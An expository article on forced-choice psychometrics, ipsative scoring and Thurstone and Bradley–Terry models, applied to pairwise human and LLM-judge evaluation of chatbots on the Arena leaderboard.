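# Forced-Choice Psychometrics and the Pairwise Evaluation of AI Models

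## What is compared and what is measured

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure psychological characteristics such as personality, attitudes and abilities. Most of its questionnaires ask people to rate one statement at a time. Forced-choice questionnaires show several statements together and ask which fits best. Psychologists developed them because people can easily distort their ratings, by accident or on purpose. Since the 1940s, psychologists have argued over what a forced choice can show about a person.

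Pairwise evaluation of AI models uses a similar format. To find out which of two chatbots is better, an evaluator shows one answer from each to a person or another AI model and asks which answer is better. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. The method shares much of its mathematics with forced-choice testing, but a forced-choice questionnaire measures the respondent, while pairwise evaluation measures the chatbots whose answers are compared.

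### Ratings and their faults

In a single-stimulus rating, a person judges one item at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. The item may be a statement about oneself, an employee's punctuality or a chatbot's answer. Such ratings are popular because they are quick to give and simple to score. They rest on the assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) describes several ways in which this assumption fails. Respondents read the category labels differently. Some avoid the ends of the scale, while others favor them. Some tend to agree with any statement, even endorsing both "I am tidy" and "I am untidy", which psychologists call acquiescence.

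Ratings of other people suffer from halo. A manager who thinks well of a subordinate on one important point gives high marks on all the others too, so a form with ten scales measures one general impression ten times. *Halo in a Multidimensional Forced-Choice Performance Evaluation Scale* (King, 1978) describes this as a persistent problem in rating job performance on several dimensions. Leniency is a simpler problem, in which the rater marks everybody high.

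Another problem is socially desirable responding, or flattering self-description. A job applicant can see that 7 is the best answer to "I am reliable". If all the applicants choose it, the employer learns nothing from the scale.

### Forced choice

In forced choice, the respondent must choose between, or rank, two or more items shown together instead of rating each one on a scale. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give an example block of four statements, shown here with a plausible trait added after each.

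- "I manage to relax easily" (calmness)
- "I am careful over detail" (conscientiousness)
- "I enjoy working with others" (sociability)
- "I set high personal standards" (ambition)

The respondent either ranks all four statements or marks one as "most like me" and one as "least like me". This format is called multidimensional forced choice because the statements measure different traits.

Nobody can agree with every statement in a forced-choice block, and there are no category labels to misread. A manager assessing a subordinate this way has to say which qualities stand out, even if the general impression is warm. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite 2007 work by Bartram in which line managers assessed behaviour at work. The correlations between their assessments and related personal attributes were up to 50% higher with forced choice than with single-stimulus ratings. Because 50% is the top of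 the range, it is a poor guide to the usual gain.

Forced choice alone does not prevent self-flattery, because an applicant will still pick the one admirable statement in a block of dull ones. Test designers therefore use desirability matching, which means grouping statements that look equally good, so that wanting to impress doesn't help an applicant choose.

US Army personnel researchers were already matching items in this way in the 1940s because they wanted an officer rating form whose scores raters could not control. Rundquist (1946) wrote in *Comparison of the Rating Check List (RCL) and Forced Choice List (FCL)* that raters using an ordinary checklist could see how they were marking a man and could raise or lower his score at will. The forced-choice form presented groups of terms such as "attentive", "easily confused", "listless", "responsible" and "sincere", and the rater marked the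 most and least descriptive term in each group. Each group held two pairs and a neutral term. The terms in a pair looked equally favorable or equally unfavorable to raters, but earlier research had shown that one predicted success as an officer better than the other. The Army kept the scoring keys secret.

Rundquist tested the formats on separate groups of officers and compared the scores with ratings by the officers' associates. Forced-choice scores correlated 0.466 with those ratings among 111 officers, and checklist scores correlated 0.345 among 123. This favours forced choice, but chance could easily produce such a gap in groups of that size, and Rundquist called the study inconclusive. A form that asked for both kinds of judgment did better than either, correlating 0.540 in the 300 cases used to build the scoring key and 0.562 in 64 cases held back as a check. Even the checklist part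 did better when a choice followed it. Rundquist guessed that raters think harder about each term when they know they will have to choose. Raters also complained about the time it took, and they preferred the plain checklist to the plain forced choice.

When the Air Force became a separate service in 1947, it still used the Army's form, which had 24 questions about which statements were most and least descriptive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Subtle Art of Evaluation*. In the 1950s the psychologist Allen Edwards applied the same idea to self-description. His Edwards Personal Preference Schedule presents pairs of statements about a person's needs, such as achievement or order, and he matched the two statements in each pair on social desirability. Occupational testing later adopted the format on a large scale. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares list the Occupational Personality Questionnaire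 and the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, both published by SHL, among the established instruments.

### Pairwise evaluation in 2026

The best-known pairwise evaluation of AI is Arena. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) launched it at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, a site for anonymous, randomised "battles" between language models. In *Chatbot Arena*, they scored the first week's votes with Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess. The site later became LMArena and is now a company, Arena.

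Arena's *How It Works* explains that a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the site reveals their names after the visitor picks the better answer. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Visitors may also choose two models by name and compare them, but Arena leaves those votes out of the leaderboard. Arena hides the names for the same reason the Army kept its keys secret: it is harder to help a favourite without knowing which choice helps it.

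Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records another source of votes. Since March 2026, the site has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May these votes have counted toward the leaderboard. Voters can choose only A or B. These battles also come in the middle of conversations, with longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena says it includes the votes because more votes give steadier ranks, which is true. But they also change the mix of tasks, so a model's score can move even if the model hasn't changed.

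On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes. Across all its formats, including images, video and web search, LMArena (2026) reported 50 million votes in January, and Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million by the middle of the year, from over 10 million monthly users.

AI developers also use the site before release. They enter unreleased models under codenames, often several variants of one model, and Arena adds a score to the public leaderboard if the developer releases the model and it meets Arena's policy. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. Its revenue passed an annual rate of $100 million within eight months of the launch of its paid service, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. Its customers are AI laboratories and other businesses, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses,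 just became a 100 million dollar business*. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net (2026), in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. A high place on the leaderboard is evidently worth money, and some of the firms that want one are Arena's paying clients.

Human votes take time to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, which is a large language model that compares or scores the outputs of AI models. The judge receives the user's prompt and two answers, with instructions to say which is better, sometimes after giving reasons. The rest of the design can stay the same, and the verdicts can go into the same statistical model as human votes.

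One way to reduce the number of match-ups is to compare each candidate only with a fixed baseline model. In Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark from the team behind Arena, an LLM judge compares each candidate's answers with the baseline's answers to the same prompts. For 20 candidates, this design needs only 20 match-ups, while a full set of pairings needs 190. However, two strong models that both beat the baseline nearly every time will look alike, and every score depends on the choice of baseline.

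Comparison has not replaced judgments of single items, even at Arena. The company's leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, opened in June 2026 and uses signs such as retries and user disapproval. In October, Arena began using an LLM judge to decide, without seeing a second agent's work, whether each command an agent runs failed because of the agent's own mistake.

### The chooser and the chosen

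The table compares three situations in which somebody, or something, picks one option over another.

| | Who chooses | What the chooser sees | What the score describes | Who gains from distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant's questionnaire | The applicant | Statements about the applicant | The applicant's traits | The applicant |
| Leaderboard vote | A visitor to the site, or an LLM judge | Two answers to one prompt | The models that wrote the answers | The models' developers |
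| Language model's questionnaire about itself | The language model | Statements about the model | The model's supposed traits | The developer, if a good profile helps the product |

When an applicant takes a forced-choice test, the same person makes the choices, is scored on them and has a motive to cheat. Forced choice developed in response to this problem. The test author controls the items and can match them for desirability before any applicant sees them.

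In a leaderboard vote, different people hold these roles. The typical voter has no stake in the result, while the developers who do have one supply the items. No one can match two chatbot answers for surface appeal in advance, since each developer is trying to make its own answers as appealing as possible. The nearest substitute is to adjust for features of an answer's style after the vote, which Arena's scoring can do. Developers with several codenamed variants can also release the one that voters liked best, which is a sensible way to build a popular product but also selects for whatever sways voters. Someone could also manipulate the votes directly, and Arena lists a paper on adversarial attacks on leaderboards among its own research.

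When a language model answers a questionnaire about itself, the arrangement again looks like a job applicant's, but the motive is less clear. The model has no job to win, though its training may have made favourable answers more likely without anyone intending it to affect a personality test. The last row of the table also depends on the assumption that the respondent has stable traits to measure, which nobody needs to defend for human applicants.

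The Army's officer form fits none of the three rows. A superior chose among adjectives to describe an officer, and the score described that officer rather than the superior or the adjectives. The superiors had a motive to distort their choices, as applicants do, but they were not the ones being scored, just as raters on a leaderboard are not.

The same set of choices can in principle be used to measure both the things compared and the people choosing. A million votes on chatbot answers contain information about the chatbots and about the voters, such as how much they like long answers. Leaderboard builders treat the voters' tastes as a nuisance to average out or adjust for, while someone studying the voters would hold the answers constant and measure the tastes themselves. In a personality questionnaire, the nuisance is how appealing each statement is, which the test author estimates and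 adjusts for to measure the respondent.

### From choices to scores

A latent trait is a characteristic that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from behaviour. People with more of the trait conscientiousness, for example, check their figures more often and more readily call themselves careful about detail. Psychologists represent each trait as a line on which every person has a position, and that position makes some answers more likely than others. The "strength" of an AI model on a leaderboard is also a latent quantity, because voters see the model's answers but can't observe its strength directly.

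Ratings can be added up to give a crude score, but choices cannot be added up so simply. Suppose that the four statements in the sample block fit one respondent 9, 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, and another 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both give the same ranking, although the first claims more of every trait. As Brown and Maydeu-Olivares point out, respondents put a statement first because they agree with it more than with the others in the block, so the same trait can rank first in one block and lower in the next without any inconsistency. Traditional scoring nevertheless awarded points for ranks, which gave every respondent the same total (an ipsative score).

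A statistical model solves this with an assumption about how choices are made. In the models relevant here, each item has a utility for the chooser at that moment, and the chooser picks the item with the higher utility. Utility depends on the chooser, the item and chance. Given enough choices, the analyst can estimate the positions that would make the observed choices most probable. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses, are two models of this kind that differ in their details.

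Leaderboards also need a statistical model for a practical reason. The 427 entries on Arena's text leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.2 million votes average about a hundred per pair, but the votes are spread unevenly. A model withdrawn in 2023, for example, cannot have been compared with one released in 2026. A raw percentage of wins would also favor models that faced weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model links entries that were never compared directly through the opponents they have in common. It assumes that one number per model is enough. If programmers prefer one model and novelists another, that number combines their preferences and shifts with each group's share of the votes.

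## Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the law of comparative judgment, a rule for turning choices between things into positions on a scale. It was originally used to scale the things being compared, according to *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* (Jansen and Schulze, 2023). Much later, psychologists adapted it to score the people making the choices. AI leaderboards use the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The two models give nearly the same scores, but Thurstone's makes it easier to see what a single score leaves out.

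### From utilities to a choice probability

Thurstone assumed that an item's utility to a judge varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a chatbot, the variation comes from the prompt, the particular answer and the voter. The judge picks item i over item k when the difference between their utilities, Uᵢ − Uₖ, is above zero.

The difference between two jointly normal quantities is also normal. Its mean is μᵢ − μₖ, and its variance is

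σᵢₖ² = σᵢ² + σₖ² − 2ρᵢₖσᵢσₖ

where ρᵢₖ is the correlation between the two utilities. The probability that the difference exceeds zero is then

P(i over k) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ) / σᵢₖ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose the means differ by 1, both standard deviations are 1 and the utilities are uncorrelated. Then σᵢₖ is 1.41, and the item with the higher mean wins Φ(0.71), or 76%, of the time. If one item's utility varies more, with a standard deviation of 2, the win rate falls to 67%. If both standard deviations are 1 but the utilities have a correlation of 0.5, the win rate rises to 84%. The means are the same in all three cases, so the win rate depends on the standard deviations and correlation of the utilities as well as the difference between their means.

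With many items there are too many variances and correlations to estimate, so Thurstone described a series of simplified cases. The simplest, Case V, sets all the variances equal and all the correlations to zero. Every σᵢₖ is then the same, and using it as the unit of the scale gives P(i over k) = Φ(μᵢ − μₖ). The formula also holds if every pair has the same nonzero correlation, because that changes every σᵢₖ by the same factor.

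### The logistic form and the Elo scale

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve:

P(i over k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sₖ))

Here sᵢ and sₖ are the items' scores, and their difference is the log-odds that i beats k. The same formula follows from random utilities if their errors have a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. With their scales matched, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

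Chess players know the logistic formula in another unit. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the Elo version, in which R is a rating:

P(i over k) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₖ − Rᵢ)/400))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76% and 400 points means 91%. One unit of natural log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this step purely cosmetic. Multiplying by 400 gives Elo points only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. Adding 1,000 doesn't affect the predictions, which depend only on differences between scores.

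Elo is also a method for updating ratings after each game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The ratings therefore keep changing and depend on the order of the games. Arena's main leaderboard instead fits ratings to all the votes at once, which suits models that do not change between votes.

### From three win rates to scores and back

In a hypothetical example, voters compare three chatbots, A, B and C, with 1,000 votes on each pair and no ties. A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 65%. A has 1,350 wins in all, B has 900 and C has 750.

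*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies the Bradley–Terry model to research proposals and finds the scores with a simple iterative rule. Each item has a strength p, the exponential of its score s, so that i beats k with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pₖ). Every strength starts at 1. For each of an item's opponents, the rule divides the number of votes between the two items by the sum of their strengths, then adds up the results. The item's new strength is its number of wins divided by that total. For A, this gives 1,350/(500 + 500) = 1.35, and B and C get 0.90 and 0.75. After a second round, rescaled so that the strengths still add up to 3, they are 1.46, 0.85 and 0.69. They settle at 1.53, 0.81 and 0.66.

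| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted gap in log-odds | Fitted gap in Elo points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.63 | 109 | 65.2% |
| B over C | 60% | 0.21 | 36 | 55.2% |
| A over C | 65% | 0.84 | 145 | 69.8% |

Every prediction is off by nearly five points. Log-odds have to add up along a chain, so the first two observed rates alone would imply that A beats C 78% of the time. The observed figure is 65%, and the fit spreads the conflict over all three pairs. Nothing is odd about the order, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. (Real cycles, in which C would beat A, are a more extreme failure of the same rule.)

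The fitted scores reproduce each chatbot's total number of wins exactly, so the misfit is visible only in the results for individual pairs. Detecting it also takes many votes. A chi-squared test, which adds up the squared errors relative to their expected size, gives about 30 here, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only one time in twenty. With 100 votes per pair, the same percentages would give 3.0, which chance could explain. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes for a place on the leaderboard, but those votes are spread across many opponents.

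When the model doesn't fit the data, the scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If A and C had 10,000 votes between them instead of 1,000, and the three win rates stayed the same, A's lead over C would shrink from 145 points to 113. Arena reweights its votes and says that this keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the pairs. Reweighting does stop the sampling from affecting the scores, but one set of scores still can't match all three win rates.

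### What one score per model assumes

A single score places every model on one scale. Voters may care about accuracy, tone and length at once, and one scale can still represent their preferences unless the weight they give each quality changes from one kind of prompt to another. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published a ranking that controlled for answer length and the number of headers, bold phrases and list elements (LMSYS, 2024). With these controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. The controls remove measured features of style from the score, but the score still combines all the remaining qualities into one number.

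The model also treats judges as interchangeable. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, so an analyst can't model each voter's tastes separately, even though one person may have voted many times. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that the results in a large Arena log had 1.71 times the variance expected from independent votes with fixed odds. Margins of error calculated on that assumption should be about 30% wider.

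The basic Bradley–Terry model has no term for the order of the answers. If the site assigns sides at random, voters' preference for the left-hand answer favours no particular model, but it pulls every win rate toward 50%. Arena found such a preference in battles that interrupt ordinary chats. It also found an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Since May 2026, Arena has included a term for each effect in its fit, so the log-odds are now the difference in scores plus these corrections.

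Equal dispersion means that every model is equally consistent. A chatbot that answers one prompt very well and the next badly breaks this assumption. Its large variance moves its chance of winning closer to 50% against every opponent, so it loses to weak opponents and beats strong ones more often than its score implies. No single score can account for both deviations, and a user who needs reliable answers would want to know about them.

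Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for AI models, because many of them are closely related. Two versions of one chatbot share training data and ways of phrasing things. When a voter likes that phrasing, both utilities rise, and the shared increase cancels in the comparison.

### Correlated errors and shared factors

General Thurstonian models drop these restrictions. Jansen and Schulze give all the utilities a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each item and a full covariance matrix. Case V is then a special case that an analyst can test against the data. The utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the analyst must fix one mean and one variance before estimating the rest.

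A factor model goes a step further and explains the covariances. With a single factor η, the utility is

Uᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η might be a voter's fondness for long answers, λᵢ would be how strongly that taste affects the utility of model i's answers, and εᵢ is the remaining error, with standard deviation ψᵢ. For a voter with a given η,

P(i over k) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ + (λᵢ − λₖ)η) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²))

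If both chatbots write equally long answers, λᵢ and λₖ are equal and a voter's taste for length has no effect. If one chatbot writes longer answers, two voters comparing the same pair of answers can be likely to prefer different ones. Researchers can use the formula to measure either the chatbots or the voters. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, calls models for these purposes "stimulus-centric" and "person-centric", respectively. Thurstonian item response theory is based on estimating η for each respondent.

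Estimating all this requires more detailed data than a leaderboard collects. In a questionnaire, each respondent judges many pairs, so the analyst can see which choices tend to occur together. An Arena vote covers only one pair, and some of the site's data do not show which votes came from the same person. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that pairwise data cannot reveal the full pattern of correlations.

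Bakshi and colleagues got round this by deciding in advance which pairs should be special. They labelled pairs of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, models from the same laboratory or unrelated. Then they gave each kind of relative a multiplier m, with unrelated pairs fixed at 1:

log-odds = mᵢₖ(sᵢ − sₖ)

A multiplier above 1 means votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. In 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024, the multiplier was 1.37 for pairs of versions, 1.26 for pairs of sizes and 1.12 for pairs of models from one laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. These percentages correspond to Elo leads of 105 and 73 points.

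Thurstone's formula predicts this. If related models have correlated utilities, σᵢₖ is smaller and the same difference in means produces more lopsided votes. If the utilities of unrelated models are uncorrelated, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, since unrelated models also learn from much the same text.

The pattern is well supported, but its size is less certain. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. These were jointly different from 1, but the evidence for each kind of relative was weak on its own. The 2024 estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs, and it falls to 1.19 when ties are counted as half-wins.

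The cause is harder to establish. In a separate data set, PRISM, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. After adjustment, their ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, which fits the idea of correlated utilities. But related models may also succeed and fail on the same prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues found signs of this when four LLM judges chose among three answers. When they pooled all the prompts, replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the others took votes mainly from the answer it copied. Within single prompts, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although two of the four judges did show it.

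### Ties and graded preferences

Thurstone's model handles ties by adding a threshold. The voter calls a tie when the difference in utilities is too small to matter, that is, when it lies between −τ and τ. This gives three outcomes:

- P(i wins) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ − τ) / σᵢₖ)
- P(k wins) = Φ((μₖ − μᵢ − τ) / σᵢₖ)
- P(tie) = the remainder

If the means differ by 0.5, σᵢₖ is 1 and τ is 0.4, then i wins 54% of votes, k wins 18% and 28% are ties. A scale with "slightly better" and "much better" needs a second threshold further out on each side. Similar extensions exist for Bradley–Terry, including a 1986 model by Tutz for ordered responses, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites. Arena's "both bad" button, by contrast, records the quality of the answers rather than the difference between them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves those votes out.

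Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. In the example, this gives i a win rate of 68%, close to the 69% it would get if voters had no tie button. Dropping the ties would give 75%. So if the threshold account is right, counting ties as half-wins is a reasonable shortcut, and votes counted this way combine fairly well with the newer Arena votes that allow only A or B.

The threshold account also predicts that ties become rarer as the gap between two models grows, but Tang and colleagues found little sign of this in 106,000 Arena battles. Ties were slightly rarer among the most mismatched pairs, but otherwise the difference in ratings barely affected the chance of a tie. The prompt mattered more. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, and ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Any competent chatbot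 can give the capital of France, so a tie on that question is weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good.

They then tested rating systems that update after each vote but ignore ties. Ignoring ties made the systems' predictions slightly more accurate, including their predictions of ties. The relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, while leaving out the same number of votes at random gave no gain. Since the systems predicted fewer than half of the three-way outcomes correctly, these gains amount to about a percentage point. Arena fits its votes in one batch, so the effect there could differ.

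In the 2024 log, Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same model also tied more often than unrelated models did, in 44% of votes against 35%. A single correlation between utilities can produce both the extra ties and the more lopsided wins. If the means differ by 0.3, τ is 0.4 and σᵢₖ is 1 with uncorrelated utilities, 30% of votes are ties and the better model wins 66% of the rest. With a correlation of 0.5, ties rise to 40% and the better model's share of the rest rises to 73%. Bakshi and colleagues fitted separate terms for ties and lopsidedness, so nobody has yet checked whether one correlation accounts for both in real votes.

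### Do richer models predict votes better?

Ameli and colleagues proposed a more general model for Arena in 2025, with terms for ties and a covariance between every pair of AI models. They built the covariances from a few factors to limit the number of parameters. Bakshi and colleagues describe that paper's results on votes held back from the fit as mixed, and they ran their own comparison. Their version of the covariance model has four parameters per AI model, or about 500, while their own correction adds six to plain Bradley–Terry: a multiplier and a tie term for each kind of relative.

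The small six-parameter correction predicted votes better than the flexible models did, as measured by log loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the actual outcome. On a random fifth of the 2024 votes, the correction reduced log loss by about 0.1%, and the reduction was roughly seven times as large for votes between related AI models. The flexible models, which had to learn from the votes alone which pairs to treat differently, reduced it by at most 0.02% overall. They did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of AI models that had never been compared in the training data. Adding the six parameters to the covariance model made it perform as well as the small correction, so the gain came from the information about which AI models were related.

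Nearly all of that gain came from predicting ties. The multipliers did improve the odds between relatives, which were about 9% too close to even under plain Bradley–Terry and about 4% with the multipliers alone. But when the team set the correction using 2024 votes and applied it to 2025 votes, they could not tell whether it improved the predicted winners.

The correction changed leaderboard scores in the 2024 log by only 2.2 Elo points on average, and none by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. Plain Bradley–Terry is therefore nearly as good for someone who only wants the ranking.

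Developers can best find out whether a new version beats the old one by comparing the two directly. In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. More direct votes improved the estimate further, but votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were.

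## Ipsative scores and constant totals

Long after Thurstone's law appeared, publishers of forced-choice questionnaires still scored respondents by counting points. When a respondent ranks the four statements in a block, the first adds three points to the scale for its trait, the second two, the third one and the last none. When the respondent marks only the statements that are most and least like them, the "most" statement gets two points, the "least" gets none, and the other two get one each. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares point out that the points in a block therefore add up to the same total whatever the respondent chooses. In a test of twenty fully ranked blocks, every respondent's scale scores add up to 120.

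Psychologists call such scores ipsative, a word Raymond Cattell coined in 1944 from the Latin for "self". *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) defines scores as ipsative if each person's scores on all the scales add up to the same total. Normative scores compare a person with other people. If calmness follows a normal distribution, someone with a normative score one standard deviation above the mean is calmer than about 84% of the population. An ipsative score for calmness compares it with the same person's other traits.

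### Two people with one profile

The two respondents from the earlier example, here called Ann and Ben, both answer twenty blocks without error. Every statement about calmness has a fit of 9 out of 10 for Ann and 4 out of 10 for Ben, and the table gives the fit of statements about the other traits.

| Trait | Fits Ann | Fits Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness | 9 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
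| Conscientiousness | 8 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Sociability | 7 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Ambition | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 120 | 120 |

Ann is more ambitious than Ben is calm, yet she scores 0 for ambition and he scores 60 for calmness. Random error would make both profiles less precise, but it would not restore the difference in level.

The profile still correctly identifies calmness as Ann's strongest trait. That may be all a careers adviser needs to help her choose between jobs. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, reports that the consensus is against ipsative tests but makes an exception for personal counselling. An employer choosing between Ann and Ben, however, needs the information that the scoring removed.

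Making scores ipsative can also reverse the order of two people on a measure. Clemans invented scores on four measures for ten graduate students, put each measure on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and then made the scores ipsative by subtracting each student's average and adding 25. One student scored 58 on the qualifying exam and another scored 50, but after the conversion their scores were 23.5 and 29.2. The first student had done even better on two other measures, so the exam became a relative weakness. Another of the four measures was the same for everybody, because all ten were first-year students. After the conversion it varied, because Clemans had subtracted a different average from the same number for each student, and it varied more than any other measure.

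### What a constant total does to correlations

The covariance of two scores measures how far they rise and fall together, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Let X₁, …, Xₖ be a person's scores on k scales, with total T. For any scale i,

Cov(Xᵢ, X₁) + Cov(Xᵢ, X₂) + … + Cov(Xᵢ, Xₖ) = Cov(Xᵢ, T) = 0

because T is the same for everyone and a constant has no covariance with anything. Each row of the covariance matrix, the table of all these values, therefore sums to zero. One term in the row is the scale's own variance, σᵢ², so the other k − 1 covariances must add up to −σᵢ². If all the scales have the same variance, dividing by it shows that the k − 1 correlations in each row add up to −1. Their average is then

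−1/(k − 1)

This is −1 for two scales, −0.5 for three and about −0.03 for thirty.

The result does not depend on how the traits are really related. Clemans proved that if every pair of traits has the same true correlation, every ipsative correlation is exactly −1/(k − 1), whether the true figure is 0 or 0.6. Three traits that usually go together will therefore appear negatively correlated. In the manual for the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, which has 15 scales, Clemans counted 68 negative correlations out of 105. If such a table showed a negative correlation between the need for order and the need for achievement, the scoring rule alone might explain it.

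The same argument applies to an outside criterion Y, such as job performance:

Cov(X₁, Y) + Cov(X₂, Y) + … + Cov(Xₖ, Y) = Cov(T, Y) = 0

If some ipsative scales correlate positively with performance, others must correlate negatively, even if every trait in the test is useful at work. Clemans calculated the size of this effect for 129 University of Washington students who had taken six tests. The mechanical knowledge test had a correlation of −0.02 with later grades, but its ipsative version had a correlation of −0.37. The correlation for a quantitative test fell from 0.31 to −0.02. Together, the six original scores had a correlation of 0.59 with grades, while the ipsative scores had a correlation of 0.47. The social studies test alone had a higher correlation, 0.53, than all the ipsative scores combined.

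A constant total also makes one scale redundant, because the other scores determine it. Clemans illustrates this with the *Study of Values*, a test by Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon that divides a fixed number of points among six values. Suppose its religious scale is the best single predictor of success in training for the ministry. A seminary could drop that scale and predict as well from the remaining five as from all six. For the same reason, the correlation matrix has no inverse, and standard regression software fails on the full set of scales.

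### Why reliability coefficients go wrong

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. The usual estimate, coefficient alpha, rises when a person's answers to the items on one scale agree. It assumes that a higher item score always indicates more of the trait, and that chance errors on different items are unrelated.

Counting points breaks both of alpha's assumptions. A statement's points depend on the other statements in its block as well as on the trait, and alpha treats the resulting differences as error. The errors are also correlated, because a mistake that raises one statement's score lowers another's in the same block.

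Brown and Maydeu-Olivares report that Helen Baron, who defended ipsative tests, thought alpha was too low for those with many scales, while the critics Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn thought ipsative tests appeared more reliable than they were. Both could be right about different tests. If a test has only two scales, every choice compares the same two traits. Alpha can then be high, but it describes how well the test measures the difference between the traits, and that difference is a poor guide to either one. In a test with many scales, each trait is compared with different traits from block to block, which lowers alpha.

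### The dispute over many scales

Critics mainly objected to using ipsative scores to compare people. Hicks (1970), as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recount, discussed scientists who have a low average on an aesthetic scale. The scientists may care about beauty as much as anybody, but their theoretical score is so high that few points are left for the aesthetic scale. *Spuriouser and Spuriouser* (Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn, 1988) similarly argued that ipsative scores cannot support comparisons between people and that the zero-sum rule creates false correlations with job performance.

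Test publishers had reasons to resist this. Their long questionnaires seemed to work in practice, and the ipsative versions gave results close to those of ordinary rating scales. Baron (1996), in *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement*, accepted that standard analyses fail when there are few scales or the scales have strong positive correlations, but defended tests with about thirty scales and low correlations. Brown, in *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, reports one of Baron's arguments. With thirty independent traits, fewer than one person in 100 million is above average on all of them or below average on all, so hardly anyone has a profile like Ann's or Ben's. Most people's overall average is close to the middle, so removing it does little harm.

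A formula in Clemans's monograph shows how much this defence depends on the traits being independent. If traits are measured without error and every pair has the correlation r, the correlation between a trait and its ipsative version is

√((1 − 1/k)(1 − r))

For uncorrelated traits, this gives 0.82 with three scales and 0.98 with thirty, which supports Baron. But if the traits correlate at 0.3 with each other, thirty scales give only 0.82, no better than three uncorrelated ones, and no number of scales can raise the figure above 0.84. The one-in-100-million figure changes even more. If the traits are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, about one person in a hundred is on the same side of the average on all thirty.

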